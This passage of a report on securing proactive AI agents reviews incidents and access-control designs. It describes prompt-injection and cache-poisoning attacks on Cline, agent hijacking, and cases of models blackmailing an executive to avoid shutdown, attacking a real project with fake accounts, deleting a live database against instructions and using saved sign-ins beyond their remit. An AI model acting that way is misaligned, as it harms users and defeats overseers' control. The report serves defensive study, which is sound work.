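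MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, describes how a researcher used an unlocked panel to take credentials for connected services from an OpenClaw configuration file. The researcher then typed requests into the chat window and gained full control of the container, the enclosed environment in which the agent ran. Krebs on Security reported O'Reilly's warning that an intruder could also read months of private messages and hide or alter what the owner saw. None of the counts records how many intruders did any of these things.

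The researchers also disagree about whose mistake it was. Censys found that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from its own machine, so the blame would lie with owners who changed the setting. The developers would be to blame if, as SecurityScorecard found, it listens on every network connection by default. Different versions or installation methods might explain the difference. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, attributes the exposure to badly configured containers, cloud installations and deliberate choices by users. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, says that people can give the agent more authority than they realise. OpenClaw decides for itself when to use its abilities and how to combine them, so a small error in its permissions can have large effects.

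### Hijacking

The attack on the coding assistant Cline began with an agent that read strangers' messages. In December 2025 Cline's developers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that people file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands on its machine, so an attacker could write an instruction in an issue's title and have Claude carry it out.

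The agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it had no direct permission to change the code. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how this limit failed. The sorting job shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who ran commands in the sorting job could push the genuine files out of the cache and replace them with tampered ones. The release job, which had access to the credentials for publishing new versions, would then load the tampered files and run the attacker's code.

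People then made the problem worse. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but nobody at Cline dealt with it until he made it public on 9 February. The developers removed the sorting job within half an hour and began replacing credentials. But they deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes the command-line version of Cline. The management page showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw.

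The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, and Cline withdrew it after about eight hours. By then it had about 4,000 downloads, according to Likhith (2026), who works at StepSecurity. Krebs on Security wrote that thousands of systems had an unwanted copy of OpenClaw. The number of machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package repeatedly, and automated build systems often do.

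Cline rates the effect on users as low. Its own program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and the company found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Cline has an incentive to play down its own breach, but its account is detailed and admits several embarrassing errors. The limited harm was due more to luck than to protection, since whoever held the token could have published something much worse.

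The attack exploited Claude and delivered OpenClaw. Claude was doing a job that a person had defined, so it was not proactive in the strict sense. But like a proactive agent, it could start work on a stranger's text while nobody was watching. The case fits the engineering view closely. Cline now writes that giving a model command access in such a setting amounts to "giving every GitHub user shell access", and its fixes removed access.

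Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who formerly worked at the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September 2026 that let an attacker hijack the agent without fooling a model. A malicious program already running under the user's account could change an undocumented setting that controlled where Muse sent speech for transcription. By redirecting the speech, the program captured the token that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

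Meta removed the setting within a day. Singleton called the flaw a local privilege escalation, in which a program already on the computer gains powers it should not have, rather than a remote exploit. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle agreed the attacker first had to run something on the Mac, but noted that a web page could trick the user into pasting in the necessary command.

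Meta's reply is correct, but "local" is less reassuring for an agent than for most programs. Wardle's attack needed no special permissions from macOS, but Muse may have its user's permission to read files, messages, notes and the calendar, and may also be connected to email and a phone. A malicious program that takes over the agent gains access that the operating system might have refused it directly. Wardle's attack was a demonstration, and Columbus reports no victims, though an employer would have trouble checking because Muse gives companies no central log.

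Much of the other evidence of hijacking also comes from researchers. MITRE's February investigation of OpenClaw describes four attacks that researchers found or demonstrated: the exposed panels, a tampered skill, a malicious link that took over the computer after one click, and a web page with hidden instructions. These cases show that the attacks work, but not how often criminals use them.

### Harm that the model chose

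In the cases so far, the agent made a mistake or somebody else took it over. A third possibility is that a model nobody has tampered with takes an action it has enough information to recognise as harmful. Much of the talk about agents as insider threats goes back to *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic experiment on this question published in June 2025.

The researchers gave models control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a harmless business goal. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock that day and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

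In a post, Anthropic defined agentic misalignment as cases where models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", and compared such a model to a trusted colleague who begins to work against the company. It said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the post as an example of writing that describes AI in human terms.

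Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged that it put the means of blackmail in the model's inbox and left few other ways to avoid the shutdown. *Deviant Machines* adds that the percentages in such studies come from scenarios that researchers revised while testing them on particular models. The 96% therefore measures how often one finished scenario produces blackmail, which has little to do with how often an office assistant would attempt it.

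A related objection is that a model might treat the situation as a test or a story. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If those statements reflect how the model judged the situation, tests would make it look safer than it is, contrary to the objection. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced its answer. *Deviant Machines* treats such reasoning as an account of the action, not as evidence of motive.

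Anthropic argued in its defence that models from different companies behaved alike, so the fault was unlikely to be specific to one company's training. Safety engineers also routinely test equipment under conditions they hope never to meet, and an experiment can show that something is possible without measuring how common it is.

Later models did much better on the same test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had attempted blackmail in it. But developers can train against a weakness they know about, and a model may still behave badly in a situation that looks different.

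In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a model's actions affected outside parties during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model practises breaking into systems to find a hidden piece of text. On 30 July the company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. It based this partly on the models having written that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic revised this account, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation.

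Nobody had doubted that the models performed the actions, but the explanation changed in six weeks, even though the company investigating had built the models. *Deviant Machines* therefore gives high confidence that an agent was responsible and only medium confidence about the cause. For another incident, in which an unmonitored agent deleted computing jobs inside Anthropic, its confidence in the cause is low. An ordinary employer has less access to the model and fewer specialists, so it will probably not be able to establish why its agent did something.

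The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was real and unrelated to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

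Those answers make it hard to call the attack a simple mistake. An agent that sends the wrong spreadsheet may not have recognised what was in it, but this model could often identify the harm when asked. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it does not represent a product that a company would buy. It does measure what protection remains if the safeguards fail, which a careful organisation also wants to know. The result is a reason not to rely on the model's restraint alone, but it can't be used to estimate the danger of an assistant that sorts mail. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder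 to interpret.

These incidents are the best evidence for treating a model as an insider that might act against the organisation. But they took place in evaluations, where the model's task was to attack computers, and in a developer's own systems, so they differ somewhat from a case where an office assistant decides to harm its user's employer. The most obvious precaution against a repeat of the institute's incident is to cut off the internet connection during the test, and an engineer would recommend that without any theory of the model's motives.

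### What the larger collections of cases add

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to establish causes by experiment. They collected 253 reports, first published between January 2025 and October 2026, of agents causing harm or carrying out an attacker's aims. They checked each report against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of the records, and the sources contradicted two more. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

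No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. In those 62, the agent did its assigned task but overlooked an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site.

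Wang and colleagues rebuilt that situation offline in two versions, which differed only in whether running the software's tests would wipe the live database or use a temporary copy. Current models wiped the live data in about half of their sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it. The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents this way, in 108 replications, and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them. Overall, five current models repeated the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause.

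The researchers also tested whether the agents had overlooked the hazard or ignored it. When they added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, reaching 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. The agents mostly avoided the hazard once warned, as one would expect if the harm came from mistakes. The Security Institute's model, by contrast, went on attacking after researchers told it that the target was real.

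One replication concerns a case that resembles office work. In September 2026 the Australian government began an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. In the replication, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions. They never did so in the 30 control sessions. Nothing in the set-up indicated that the access was for somebody else's purposes.

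*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. Among the records with actual harm, 92 involve attacks or attempted attacks in real use and 87 involve failures without an attacker, a nearly even split compared with 62 out of 72 for Wang and colleagues. The registry goes back to 2022 and includes cases where the AI system was the target or where a person acted on its output, whereas Wang and colleagues count only events in which an agent used a tool. Among reported cases, then, mistakes cause most of the harm that agents do through their own actions, but perhaps not most of the harm connected with agents.

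*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined complaints from OpenClaw's users and developers in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. It found 521 examples of security weaknesses, concentrated in access control, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. This is weaker support for the engineering view than it seems, because the study sorted the complaints with a standard list of software weaknesses, which was always likely to make them look like software weaknesses. It also counted reported concerns whether or not anyone could exploit them.

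The best-known cases sort as follows.

| Main cause | Case | Known harm | Quality of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Bulk deletion of email | Her own posts and screenshots |
| Mistake | Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | Staff could see data without authorisation for over two hours | Incident report seen by The Information; Meta confirmed the incident |
| Mistake, according to Meta | Muse's messages about bank balances, November 2026 | Alarm, but no proven leak | Internal posts seen by Reuters; no outside check of Meta's explanation |
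| Permission broader than the user realised | Muse and Signal, autumn 2026 | Loss of privacy | An employee's post; Reuters reproduced the access |
| Misconfiguration | Exposed OpenClaw panels, from January 2026 | A researcher obtained credentials; thefts unknown | Several scans with different methods |
| Hijacking | Cline, February 2026 | Unwanted software, in about 4,000 downloads | Detailed post-mortem and outside detection |
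| Hijacking | Wardle's Muse flaw, September 2026 | None known | Demonstration; Meta fixed the flaw |
| Model's own choice | Blackmail experiments, June 2025 | None, since the company was fictional | Controlled experiment |
| Model's own choice, with the explanation revised | Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Effects on outside parties | The developer's own reports |
| Model's own choice | UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | None, according to the institute | Reports by the institute and Anthropic |

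Counting the rows would not show which danger is most common. That requires dividing the number of harmful events by the number of times agents ran, and both numbers are missing. About a quarter of the people who set up a Muse account use it each day, but nobody has published how many actions it takes for them. The number of harmful events is just as uncertain. Yue's deleted emails became news because of her job, and Fortune (2026) called her the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. If an accountant had lost the same messages, the public would probably not have heard about it. Developers also choose what to disclose, and OpenAI warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

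Percentages from a large catalogue have the same problem. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 24% of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted involved actual harm, but the figure is 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Many of those sites publish researchers' demonstrations, which seldom hurt anyone. The registry also records harm in 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems and only 8% of cases with assistants that needed approval. This gap may reflect which cases people chose to report rather than any protection from approval, since the approval group contains just one attack in real use and one failure without an attacker.

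## Whose identity and permissions an agent should use

Companies usually grant access by role. For example, Ines, an invented finance clerk, works until five o'clock. She reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, enters the invoices in the accounting system and prepares payments for a manager to release. She can edit suppliers' bank details, and she can still open the payroll files because she covered for a colleague last spring. She doesn't look at payroll, because she has no reason to and knows it would be wrong.

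*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that security engineers have wanted since 1975 to match permissions to individual tasks. Companies settled for roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. Access control therefore depends partly on the employee's own judgement.

An agent that acts on inferred goals might use any of Ines's access at any hour, and its judgement is a weaker restraint than hers. In Wang and colleagues' replication of the health-portal incident, models almost always used a saved sign-in to enter the restricted area. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested whether hostile text could make four models misuse access they legitimately held. The attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agents decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when they first wrote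 a plan. The attacks were carefully written and the models, such as GPT-5, are no longer the newest, so the rates are a poor guide to the risk from ordinary mail. They do show that a company can't expect an agent to avoid using permissions it doesn't need.

An employer can let the agent work through Ines's accounts or give it an account of its own. The employer also has to decide how much of that access the agent can use at any one time.

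### Acting as the user

xAI's Grok Bot takes the first approach. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, a Bot has "no identity or credentials of its own" and acts as the employee who is signed in. It can therefore never hold more access than she does, and every action leads back to a named person. The Bot runs on a cloud computer operated by Cursor, which makes coding tools. Ines would sign in to her work applications on that computer through her employer's usual sign-in service, much as she would on a new laptop. The employer has no extra accounts to create or audit.

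A Bot also starts with no access. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* says that a Bot can use only the accounts and apps that its user or team connects. Ines could connect her mail and the accounting system and leave payroll out. But once she signs the Bot in to the accounting system, that system will let it do whatever she can do there, including changing a supplier's bank details.

All of one person's Bots share a computer, so a login that the person sets up for one Bot is available to the others. Cursor advises customers to create a separate Cursor user for any job that needs its own credentials, which comes close to giving the agent its own identity.

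xAI acknowledges an exception to the promise that a Bot never exceeds its owner's access. Connectors, which link a Bot to other services, may use a team's or a service's credentials if the team manages them. Sharing a Bot causes a different problem, because the apps, files and secrets that its owner adds become available in the chats of every colleague it is shared with. If Ines added the accounting system to a shared Bot, a salesman could ask it about supplier payments that he has no right to see, even though the Bot would have no more access than Ines. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and it can happen without an attacker.

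### An account for the agent

Microsoft's alternative is Entra Agent ID, part of the service that many companies use to manage accounts and sign-ins. Microsoft asserts that "every single agent needs an identity" and compares that identity to a car's identification number.

An administrator begins with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. Each agent made from it gets an agent identity, a separate account with its own permissions. Microsoft distinguishes the agent's owner, who looks after it technically, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it should continue. Disabling the blueprint blocks every agent made from it, which would help if a supplier's update made them all misbehave. But Microsoft warns that an attacker who compromises the blueprint could affect all its agents, because it holds their credentials.

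Microsoft advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account. Sign-in rules may require a second factor, such as a code on a phone, that an agent cannot supply. Automatic checks on joiners and leavers may also remove its access by mistake. If the agent needs a mailbox, the company can pair its identity with a special user account that Entra marks as belonging to an agent. In the most autonomous arrangement Microsoft describes, a "digital worker" has a mailbox, a place in the address list and a human manager.

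An agent identity can work in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal for proactive agents. The table follows Microsoft's planning guide.

| | Interactive | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Is a user signed in? | Yes | No |
| Whom the access token names | The user, with the agent recorded as acting for her | The agent |
| Who consents to the access | The user or an administrator | An administrator |
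| What the agent can reach | The signed-in user's data | Data across the organisation |
| Typical work | Answering questions in a chat | Background and scheduled jobs |

The interactive pattern combines the two designs. The agent has its own identity, but Ines's permissions still limit what it can reach, and the token identifies both Ines and the agent. This pattern suits an assistant that she is talking to.

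A proactive agent also works when Ines is absent, and Microsoft's guide directs designers to the autonomous pattern for scheduled work. It suggests that an agent needing both patterns should use each where it fits. Such an agent would be limited to Ines's data while she was using it, but overnight it could have what the guide calls "broad, tenant-wide access" (a tenant is one organisation's whole Microsoft environment). Its access would then be widest while it was acting on its own guesses and nobody was watching.

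Administrators can prevent this by granting very little, and Microsoft tells them to limit permissions to particular resources or sites. Creating a separate identity doesn't set those limits for them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft's system blocked 97 and allowed 944. No sensible administrator would grant most of those, but Microsoft leaves the decision almost entirely to them.

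Government bodies generally favour separate identities for agents. In *Back to the Future*, two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argue that an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. They object to people giving agents their passwords or running agents inside a user's local account, because both let the agent impersonate the user. OpenClaw runs on its user's own computer, so it can easily end up able to do this.

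The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a central register. Systems would refuse any agent not in the register, and staff would regularly compare the register with the agents that are running. These checks might miss a shadow agent that uses an employee's login, because it would look like the employee.

None of this is a finished standard. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", which nearly describes a proactive agent. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity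 and Authorization* still lists the project as collecting comments.

### How the designs compare in practice

| | Acting as the user | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every action carries an employee's name, whether she or the agent took it | The agent has its own name, and a sponsor answers for it |
| Offboarding | The agent loses access when the employee does, apart from loose ends | The agent can outlast the employee, so someone must reassign or remove it |
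| Excess access | Normally no more than the user's, which is often too much | Much less than the user's, or much more, as the administrator decides |
| Administrative load | No extra accounts | Sponsors, reviews, credentials and separate sign-in rules |

xAI's claim about attribution is true in a limited sense. If a Bot prepares a fraudulent payment, the company knows whose Bot it was. But if other systems see only Ines, she can't prove that she didn't prepare the payment herself, and her employer can't disprove her claim that the Bot did it. NIST considers this a particular problem for financial transactions, where the parties need firm evidence of who authorised what. A token that names both Ines and the agent is better than either name alone. Even with separate identities, investigators have some work to do, because Microsoft's audit logs do not distinguish agents from other accounts by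 default.

Offboarding is easier when the agent acts as the user, at least for a personal assistant. When Ines leaves, her employer removes her from the sign-in service, which ends the sessions that depend on it. But some of the cleanup is easy to miss. xAI warns that stopping an employee's cloud computer ends the current work without removing access, and that deleting a Bot leaves its files and browser sessions behind. Someone also has to cancel the routines and revoke each connector's authorisation at the service it connects to.

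A separate identity is more useful if the agent does a department's work and should continue after Ines has gone. Microsoft lets organisations reassign sponsors automatically, so that someone can remain responsible for the agent. This would be a poor outcome for a personal agent, because her successor would inherit a program that has spent months learning from Ines's mail. Microsoft says that deleting the agent's identity doesn't delete its paired user account, if it had one. Nobody can sign in with that account, but an administrator has to delete it by hand.

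The biggest drawback of separate identities is the administrative work. Microsoft recommends that sponsors confirm every six to twelve months that each agent is still needed. It also recommends quarterly searches for agents without a sponsor, new certificates at least once a year, and sign-in policies specific to agents. A company with 5,000 personal agents would need between 5,000 and 10,000 confirmations a year, and many sponsors would probably confirm without checking.

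Microsoft intends its pattern of one agent identity per user for tens or low hundreds of agents, "not one per directory user". A single identity can serve many employees if each is signed in and the tokens identify them, but that does not cover work the agent does overnight.

An agent that acts as the user is therefore easier to run, but a separate identity gives the employer more control if it has the staff to use it. That extra control is worth having for something as consequential as payments. The most promising arrangement is for the agent to use a token naming both itself and Ines when she has asked for something, and a separate identity with very narrow permissions when she has not. Microsoft's product allows this, but an administrator who follows the "broad" description of autonomous access would create a much riskier setup.

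### Limiting what an agent can do in one run

Whichever identity an agent uses, its employer can limit how much authority is available during a particular run. Delegated tokens are the usual starting point. They rely on OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. In the version described in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, the steps are roughly these:

1. Ines signs in to an application and consents to the agent having certain access, such as reading her mail. The list of what it may do is the token's scope.
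2. The application passes the agent's software a token showing that Ines has signed in.
3. The software exchanges it for a new token, which names Ines as the user and the agent as the party acting for her.
4. The agent presents the new token to the mail system, which checks the scope and expiry time and applies Ines's own permissions.
5. When the token expires, the agent needs another one.

Expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful, which matters because many tokens work for anyone who gets hold of them, as NIST points out. Newer tokens can also require the holder to prove possession of a secret key. Scope is often too coarse, since permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request narrower permissions. For Ines's agent, that might be permission to prepare one payment of a stated amount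 to one supplier.

#### Checking each action

A token shows only what someone allowed when it was issued. The support agent in the six agencies' example went wrong because it relied on permissions that nobody had checked since it started up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about timers, observing that an action someone authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. The system should therefore check an agent's authority both when somebody sets a timer and when it fires.

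In *AGENTCAP* (2026), software between the agent and its tools forwards a proposed action only if the agent holds a capability that covers it. These capabilities are a modern form of the keys that Hardy recommended for the Tymshare compiler.

Checking each action separately can still miss a harmful combination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that each boundary information crosses needs its own decision, so permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Dana's agent was allowed to open the spreadsheet of confidential margins and to email the client. A check on whether it could send that file to the client might have stopped the leak.

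*AC4A* (2026) shows how finely a system can divide permissions. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read flight data could search for flights but not book one. After the user granted permission to create a booking, the agent still could not see her payment card until she allowed that too. In web browsers, the system also covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent can read them. The researchers triggered some of the blocked requests themselves to show that the controls worked, so the demonstration does not measure how well the controls would withstand an attacker. A user who had to grant this many permissions every day might stop reading the requests.

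#### Access that ends with the task

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and extra rights that end with the step that requires them. Microsoft supports a stricter version, in which software creates an agent identity for one task and deletes it afterwards. An attacker who hijacked that agent would lose access when the task ended. But creating the identity causes an unpredictable delay, and Microsoft says that creating one for every document or meeting is impractical at high volume.

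*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) ties authority to a task record instead. On the company PCs it describes, the agent starts in read-only mode, with no tools and no permission to act. A task record shows who assigned the work and which program is currently doing it, and the software checks both the task and the proposed action before running a protected tool. Each intended result also has an identifier that stays the same if the agent tries again, so an accounting system could recognise and refuse a second attempt at the same payment. However, according to the paper, enforcement depends on the route an action takes, and one of the system's monitors can only flag activity after it happens.

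#### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can use a credential without possessing it. xAI says that when a Grok Bot uses a connector, the access token stays on Cursor's servers. The Bot sends a request, and the server contacts the other service for it. Microsoft's agent identities also have no credentials of their own, because the blueprint obtains tokens for them.

Keeping credentials on a server outside the agent protects them from theft. The researcher who entered an exposed OpenClaw control panel could take credentials for other services because they were in the agent's configuration file. If the server held them instead, an intruder would lose access once somebody stopped the agent. Until then, a hijacked agent could still send messages or change records through the server, and its requests would appear to come from the usual agent.

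Grok Bot's protection also has a gap. Once Ines signs in to a website, it stays signed in on the Bot's computer, where all her Bots can use it.

#### Separating reading from writing

The agencies also suggest dividing an agent system into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with firm boundaries between them. For Ines, one session would read a supplier's email but could not send or change anything. It would pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. A second session could prepare a payment from those fields but would never see the email.

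A hidden instruction to forward the payroll files would not reach the second session, which accepts only numbers. A false amount would still get through. If the first session could leave free-text notes for the second, those notes could carry the attacker's instruction.

CaMeL, a design described by the Frontier Model Forum, enforces a similar separation. It turns the user's command into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Text from an email can supply a value to the program but cannot add a step, so the protection works even if no model notices the attack. However, CaMeL needs a user command to translate, and a proactive agent often has none.

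### Permissions derived from the task

All these controls require someone to decide which permissions a run needs. Ines won't list them every time she wants an invoice paid, so researchers have tried to derive the list from her request.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* finds it feasible to set an agent's permissions for each task. The task arrives as text, so software can combine it with the employee's role and company policy to calculate the permissions when someone assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a credential it was never issued, however capable it is or however cleverly someone has tricked it. This is an important advantage over relying on the model to resist attacks, because the protection should not weaken as models improve.

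The methods differ in how much they trust a model to set the limits. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares several:

| System | How it limits the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules about tools and the details passed to them; extending the rules needs approval | The first set of rules may be too generous |
| PAuth | Software derives limits from the task and tracks where the values came from | An ambiguous task may not settle the limits |
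| Task Shield | A model checks whether each step contributes to the user's goal | An attacker may persuade the checking model too |

The last column assesses the designs and does not list failures observed in tests. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* also offers a useful way to test such controls, which is to replay the same agent request under different ones. This separates whether someone fooled the agent from whether harm followed, a difference that matters because an employer can tolerate a fooled agent if the payment system refuses the payment.

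A test of security alone would be misleading, because a control that stops the agent from doing anything also stops every attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) therefore counts the cases in which the agent both stayed secure and finished the user's task. Results from other systems show that security and task completion can diverge widely.

*APPA* (2026) labels information to control where it may go. Its tests included 20 multi-step company tasks. With enforcement off, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of their tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With enforcement on, the researchers observed no successful attacks. Much of the system's usefulness came from helping the agent recover after a refusal, for example by showing it a permitted way to continue. One agent completed only 35% of the company tasks when the researchers removed those suggestions, and 56.5% when they instead removed its ability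 to continue the work in a separate branch. No attacks succeeded in either case, so measuring security alone would have missed the difference in completed tasks.

If a permission check blocks an action without offering an alternative, employees will find the agent useless and may connect one of their own. When Ines's agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, for example, a good refusal would include the option of asking her to do it.

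Restricting an agent can have little effect on how well it does simpler work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) tested a system with rules that the agent cannot override, using 214 tasks and 52 tools. The restricted agent was correct about as often as an unrestricted one, or more often, both on tasks that needed one tool and on those that needed three or more. Tasks like these have fairly clear requirements, unlike an instruction to look after the payments inbox.

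Deriving permissions from a task is sound only if the right person wrote the task. When Ines writes "prepare the payment for invoice 4471", her words can reasonably determine what the agent may do. But a proactive agent may read an email, decide that something needs paying and write the task itself. If software then derives permissions from that task, the sender of the email has helped determine them. A fraudster could get the access he wanted by sending a convincing invoice, without having to defeat the permission system.

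*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule that "Context informs; grants authorize." An agent can learn from an email that an invoice exists, but the email cannot expand what the agent is allowed to do about it. Permissions have to come from someone entitled to grant them, and the system should identify that person by the source of a message, not its contents. The paper also says that an agent may give another agent no more authority than it has itself. Otherwise a restricted agent could escape its limits by asking a more powerful one for help.

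### Limits for a finance clerk's agent

In Ines's case, the agent's authority should therefore depend on what started the run. The following settings are one reasonable choice for a company that requires a manager to release every payment.

| | When Ines asks | When a timer fires | When an outside email sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A short-lived token naming Ines and the agent | The agent's own account, with read-only access to invoices | The agent's own account, with access to one message |
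| May read | The invoice she names, its purchase order and the supplier's record | Invoices already in the accounting system and their due dates | That message and its attachments |
| May draft | A payment to the bank account on file, or a reply to the supplier | A list of payments due that week | An invoice entry marked "unverified" |
| May execute | Submit that one payment for the manager to release | Send the list to Ines | Save the draft entry and alert Ines |

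The agent may never open payroll, edit a supplier's bank details or release a payment. Ines can still do the first two herself, but the agent doesn't need those permissions for this job, so it should not inherit them from her.

Suppose an email arrives at 2 a.m. on Tuesday. It appears to come from a regular supplier, contains an invoice for $18,400 and asks the company to use a new bank account. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. Ordinary software compares the account with the one on file and finds a mismatch. The agent saves an unverified entry and alerts Ines. At 7 a.m., a timer starts a separate run that lists the payments due that week. The new invoice isn't on the list because nobody has verified it.

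At nine Ines sees the alert and phones the supplier on the number in the company's records. The supplier knows nothing about a new account. Ines rejects the invoice and asks the agent to prepare payment for a genuine one from the same supplier, invoice 4471. The agent receives a token that lasts ten minutes and covers only that invoice. Before accepting the payment, the accounting system checks that the invoice is still unpaid and that the money will go to the account on file. If the connection drops and the agent tries again, the identifier prevents a duplicate payment.

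If the agent had had unrestricted use of Ines's login, it could have changed the bank details at two in the morning and prepared the payment, and the manager would have seen an ordinary request from Ines. If it had had a separate identity with access across the organisation, it might also have searched other people's mail for evidence that the new account was genuine, and sent some of what it found to the fraudster in a reply. A good model might have been suspicious and done neither, but the narrower permissions protect the company even if the model isn't suspicious.

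A scheduled run, covered in the middle column, should drop to the permissions in the last column when it opens outside mail, and stay there until it ends. Many scheduled runs begin by opening the inbox, as in OpenClaw's sample checklist. If such a run kept the timer's permissions after reading a stranger's message, the sender could get around the limits on outside email by waiting for the next timer. Any notes the run saves after opening outside mail should carry a label showing their source, so that a later run doesn't treat them as Ines's instructions.

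Her requests can raise the same difficulty. If she tells the agent to "pay whatever came in this morning", whoever sent the emails decides who gets paid and how much. The agent should draft the payments and submit them only after she has confirmed each payee and amount.

Grok Bot already treats emails differently depending on whether someone asked for them, even if the wording is identical. An employer can let employees' Bots have their own email addresses. Cursor explains that if someone asks for an email in a chat, the Bot can send it once an automated reviewer allows it or that person approves it. If the Bot writes an email on its own, including during a scheduled routine, the email stays a draft until the person presses "Send".

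These limits would make a proactive agent less attractive, because it could not pay an urgent invoice overnight or secure a discount that expires at midnight. The company could make an exception for a regular bill, such as rent, by fixing the payee, amount and date in advance so that no email could alter the payment. But a standing order at the bank would do the same job without an agent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider such lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work.

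## Whether approval before an action works

An employer can give an agent a permission and still require a person to approve each use of it, as Ines's company does by having a manager release every payment. This works only if something other than the agent enforces it. Nothing enforced Summer Yue's instruction to "confirm before acting". Several products now put a separate check between the agent and the action. The protection this gives depends on how well the person or program doing the checking can tell bad actions from good ones.

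### Approving work that nobody requested

If Ines asks her agent to pay invoice 4471, she can compare the approval request with what she asked for. When a proactive agent chose the task, she has no instruction of her own to compare the request with. She has to work out why the agent proposed the task and whether it should go ahead, usually while she is doing something else.

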